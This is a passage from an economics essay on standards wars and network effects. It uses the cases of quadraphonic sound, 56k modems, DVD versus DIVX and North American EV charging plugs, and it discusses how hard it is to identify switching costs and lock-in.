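Having a single challenger probably helped too. Sony and Philips had each demonstrated an optical disc in the late 1970s, but they agreed on a common format before launch. By contrast, *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) describes quadraphonic sound, which promised concert-like music at home in the early 1970s. Columbia and a partnership of JVC and RCA introduced incompatible versions. Buyers worried about choosing the losing one, and both had failed by the middle of the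 decade. This outcome is a risk in Kretschmer's model of two newcomers, although quadraphonic sound also needed extra speakers and may have appealed to fewer people anyway.

### Modems that divided the market

Two new standards also competed in 1997, when modems that could receive data over a telephone line at up to 56 kilobits a second went on sale. US Robotics sold X2 modems, and a group led by Rockwell and Lucent backed K56flex. Both standards offered about the same speed, but only if the customer and the internet provider used the same one. Otherwise, the connection fell back to an older, slower standard.

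In *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (2006), Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman studied whether the providers in an area tended to choose the same standard. If four providers chose independently and the two standards were equally popular, all four would match in one area out of eight on average, and they would split evenly in three out of eight. Matches should be more common than this if providers want to coordinate, and even splits should be more common if they want to differ from each other.

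They found that a provider was less likely to adopt a standard if more of its competitors had adopted it. By choosing the other standard, a provider could serve customers whom its competitors couldn't serve as well. This supports the assumption in Rysman's model of waiting that a second firm may prefer to be the only one serving a standard's enthusiasts.

The division ended in 1998, when the International Telecommunication Union approved a common standard, V.90. Many modem owners could switch with a software update, so their switching costs were low. *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading in this case, and examines how sales and the negotiations over the common standard affected each other. The providers' incentives seem to have been a greater obstacle to agreement than switching costs.

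### The announcement that may have delayed DVD

The companies behind DVD wanted to avoid such a contest and agreed on one format before launching it in the United States in early 1997. That September, the electronics chain Circuit City announced a rival called DIVX. A DIVX disc would cost $4 to $5 and play for 48 hours after its first use, after which the owner could pay again to watch it. DIVX players could also play ordinary DVDs, but DVD players couldn't play DIVX discs.

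Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, examined whether the announcement of DIVX made people wait to buy DVD players. They used monthly sales of players to shops from April 1997 to June 2000, and allowed for price, season and the availability of films. They estimated that the announcement reduced sales by about 20% between September and December 1997. Weekly figures also suggest that people waited, since sales of DVD players fell throughout the last three months of 1997 but rose strongly before Christmas in 1998.

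The estimate is imprecise. The reported coefficient and its t-statistic of 1.51 imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 7%. The estimate also rests on a single four-month period, when other things may have reduced sales. But the explanation is plausible, because people on internet forums said at the time that they were waiting to see which format would win, and some studios had promised films for DIVX while holding back from DVD.

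The effect didn't last. Circuit City demonstrated only a prototype in January 1998, didn't launch DIVX nationally until that September, and abandoned it in June 1999. By then there were at least 1.9 million DVD players and at most 165,000 DIVX players. Dranove and Gandal found no clear change in sales when DIVX was launched or when it was withdrawn.

DIVX players could also play DVDs, which protected their buyers but may have hurt the DIVX format. A studio could reach the owners of both kinds of player by releasing a film on DVD, so it had little reason to release one only on DIVX. At the end of May 1999, 3,317 titles were available on DVD and 471 on DIVX, fewer than 100 of which were exclusive to DIVX. The converter models leave out this response by suppliers. Dranove and Gandal doubt, however, that DIVX would have done better if it had been fully incompatible with DVD, because DVD had a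 head start.

Film availability had a clearer effect on DVD player sales than the announcement did. Dranove and Gandal estimate that a one percentage point increase in the share of the 100 most successful films available on DVD raised player sales by about 5%. This is evidence of an indirect network effect, but studios also released more films because more people were buying players. To account for this, Dranove and Gandal predicted film availability from the numbers of video recorders, camcorders and compact disc players already in use. They acknowledge that these numbers may be related to DVD sales in other ways. All of them rose over the period, as did public awareness of DVD, so the 5% may include some effect of that awareness.

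### Charging plugs for electric cars

In North America, Tesla used its own fast-charging plug for its electric cars, while most other carmakers adopted the Combined Charging System, or CCS. For those carmakers and their customers, CCS was the incumbent, A, and Tesla's plug was the challenger, B. But B already had more users in the market as a whole. When Tesla published its design in November 2022, it reported that cars with its plug outnumbered CCS cars two to one.

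Ford agreed to adopt Tesla's plug in May 2023, and General Motors did two weeks later. By February 2024, nearly every major carmaker selling electric cars in the region had done the same. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, published a specification for the plug under the name J3400, so the plug no longer depended on Tesla alone. These carmakers' first models with the socket built in reached customers in 2025, and by 2026 Hyundai, Toyota, Nissan and others were selling cars with it.

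Tesla's plug is smaller and lighter than CCS. But the carmakers that adopted it emphasised access to Tesla's large charging network in their announcements, which suggests that the network effect mattered more than the plug's design. In Europe, by contrast, Tesla has sold the Model 3 with a CCS socket since 2019. Rules there require public fast chargers to support the European version of CCS.

Three features of the North American contest made a quick change possible. A few large firms made the decision, and each could see what the others did, much as in Farrell and Saloner's model of users who decide in turn. Carmakers also redesign their models regularly, so they could add the new socket without altering cars they had already sold. Because the new standard uses the same communication method as CCS, a fairly simple adapter lets an older car use a newer charger.

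The adapters also mean that CCS is still not fully displaced. Cars with CCS sockets may remain on the road for well over a decade, and charging companies have reason to keep serving them. Many have added Tesla's plug while keeping CCS. Carmakers and charging companies have paid most of the cost of the change, while existing owners have needed only an adapter.

### Why staying put is hard to interpret

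In most of these contests, we can see whether people stayed with an option or left it, but not why. Someone may keep buying the same product because switching is expensive, because they like it, because their friends use it, or out of habit.

Suppose switching is free, half of all households choose A 90% of the time, and the other half choose B 90% of the time. A household that bought A last time has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% chance of buying it again. Now suppose all households have the same tastes, but a switching cost makes them repeat their last choice 82% of the time. A researcher who compares each purchase only with the one before it can't tell these two populations apart.

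A longer purchase history can distinguish tastes from switching costs. Suppose a household bought A and then B. If tastes drive its choices, it has a 50% chance of choosing B next, because the two purchases cancel out as evidence of its preferences. If switching costs drive them, the chance is 82%, because only the last purchase matters. In practice, tastes also change over time, so the evidence rarely distinguishes the two this clearly.

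Newcomers face no switching cost, so if they also choose A, its popularity must have some other cause, such as its quality or its network. A change in the rules can also help separate switching costs from network effects. When new rules let customers keep their phone numbers after changing networks, switching costs fell, but the number of people they could call stayed the same.

Network effects are no easier to identify. Similar tastes among friends can look like influence, as they did among the academics who joined Bluesky, and a product's quality can look like a network effect. The best evidence comes from events that change the expected size of a network without changing the product. The DIVX announcement was one such event, because it didn't affect how well DVD players worked.

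### Which contests become famous

Researchers didn't choose most of these cases at random. QWERTY, for example, attracted attention because it seemed to show millions of people using the wrong keyboard every day. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) describes David's account as a paradigm case for the study of path dependence, in which early events influence later outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis counted 28 citations of David's account in 1994 alone.

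This kind of selection can make lock-in seem much more common than it is. Suppose a better option loses in 50 out of 1,000 contests. If researchers publish studies of 40% of those cases and 2% of the others, they will produce 20 studies of a better option losing and 19 of other outcomes. Just over half of the published cases would then show an outcome that occurs in only 5% of contests.

Spulber describes the evidence for lock-in as anecdotal and concludes that lock-in is rare. But some of the best examples may be missing from the record. A better product may disappear before anyone tests it properly, and investors may never fund one they expect to fail for lack of users.

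Liebowitz and Margolis cite Windows replacing DOS and computers replacing typewriters as examples of successful challengers. They also note that DOS users could keep their hardware when they moved to Windows, but had to buy a new machine to move to a Macintosh. The Windows example therefore shows that users will leave an incumbent when much of what they own still works, but it provides little evidence of what they do when they have to start again.

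David wrote that the QWERTY story alone "does not establish how much of the world works this way". To find out, researchers would have to list challengers when they are launched, before anyone knows which will succeed, and measure their quality and the cost of switching to them. Dranove and Gandal cite a study by Barry Bayus and colleagues that used this kind of broad sample for a narrower question, how soon products ship after they are announced. Of 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995, only about half shipped within three months of the announcement, and more than a fifth took over nine months.
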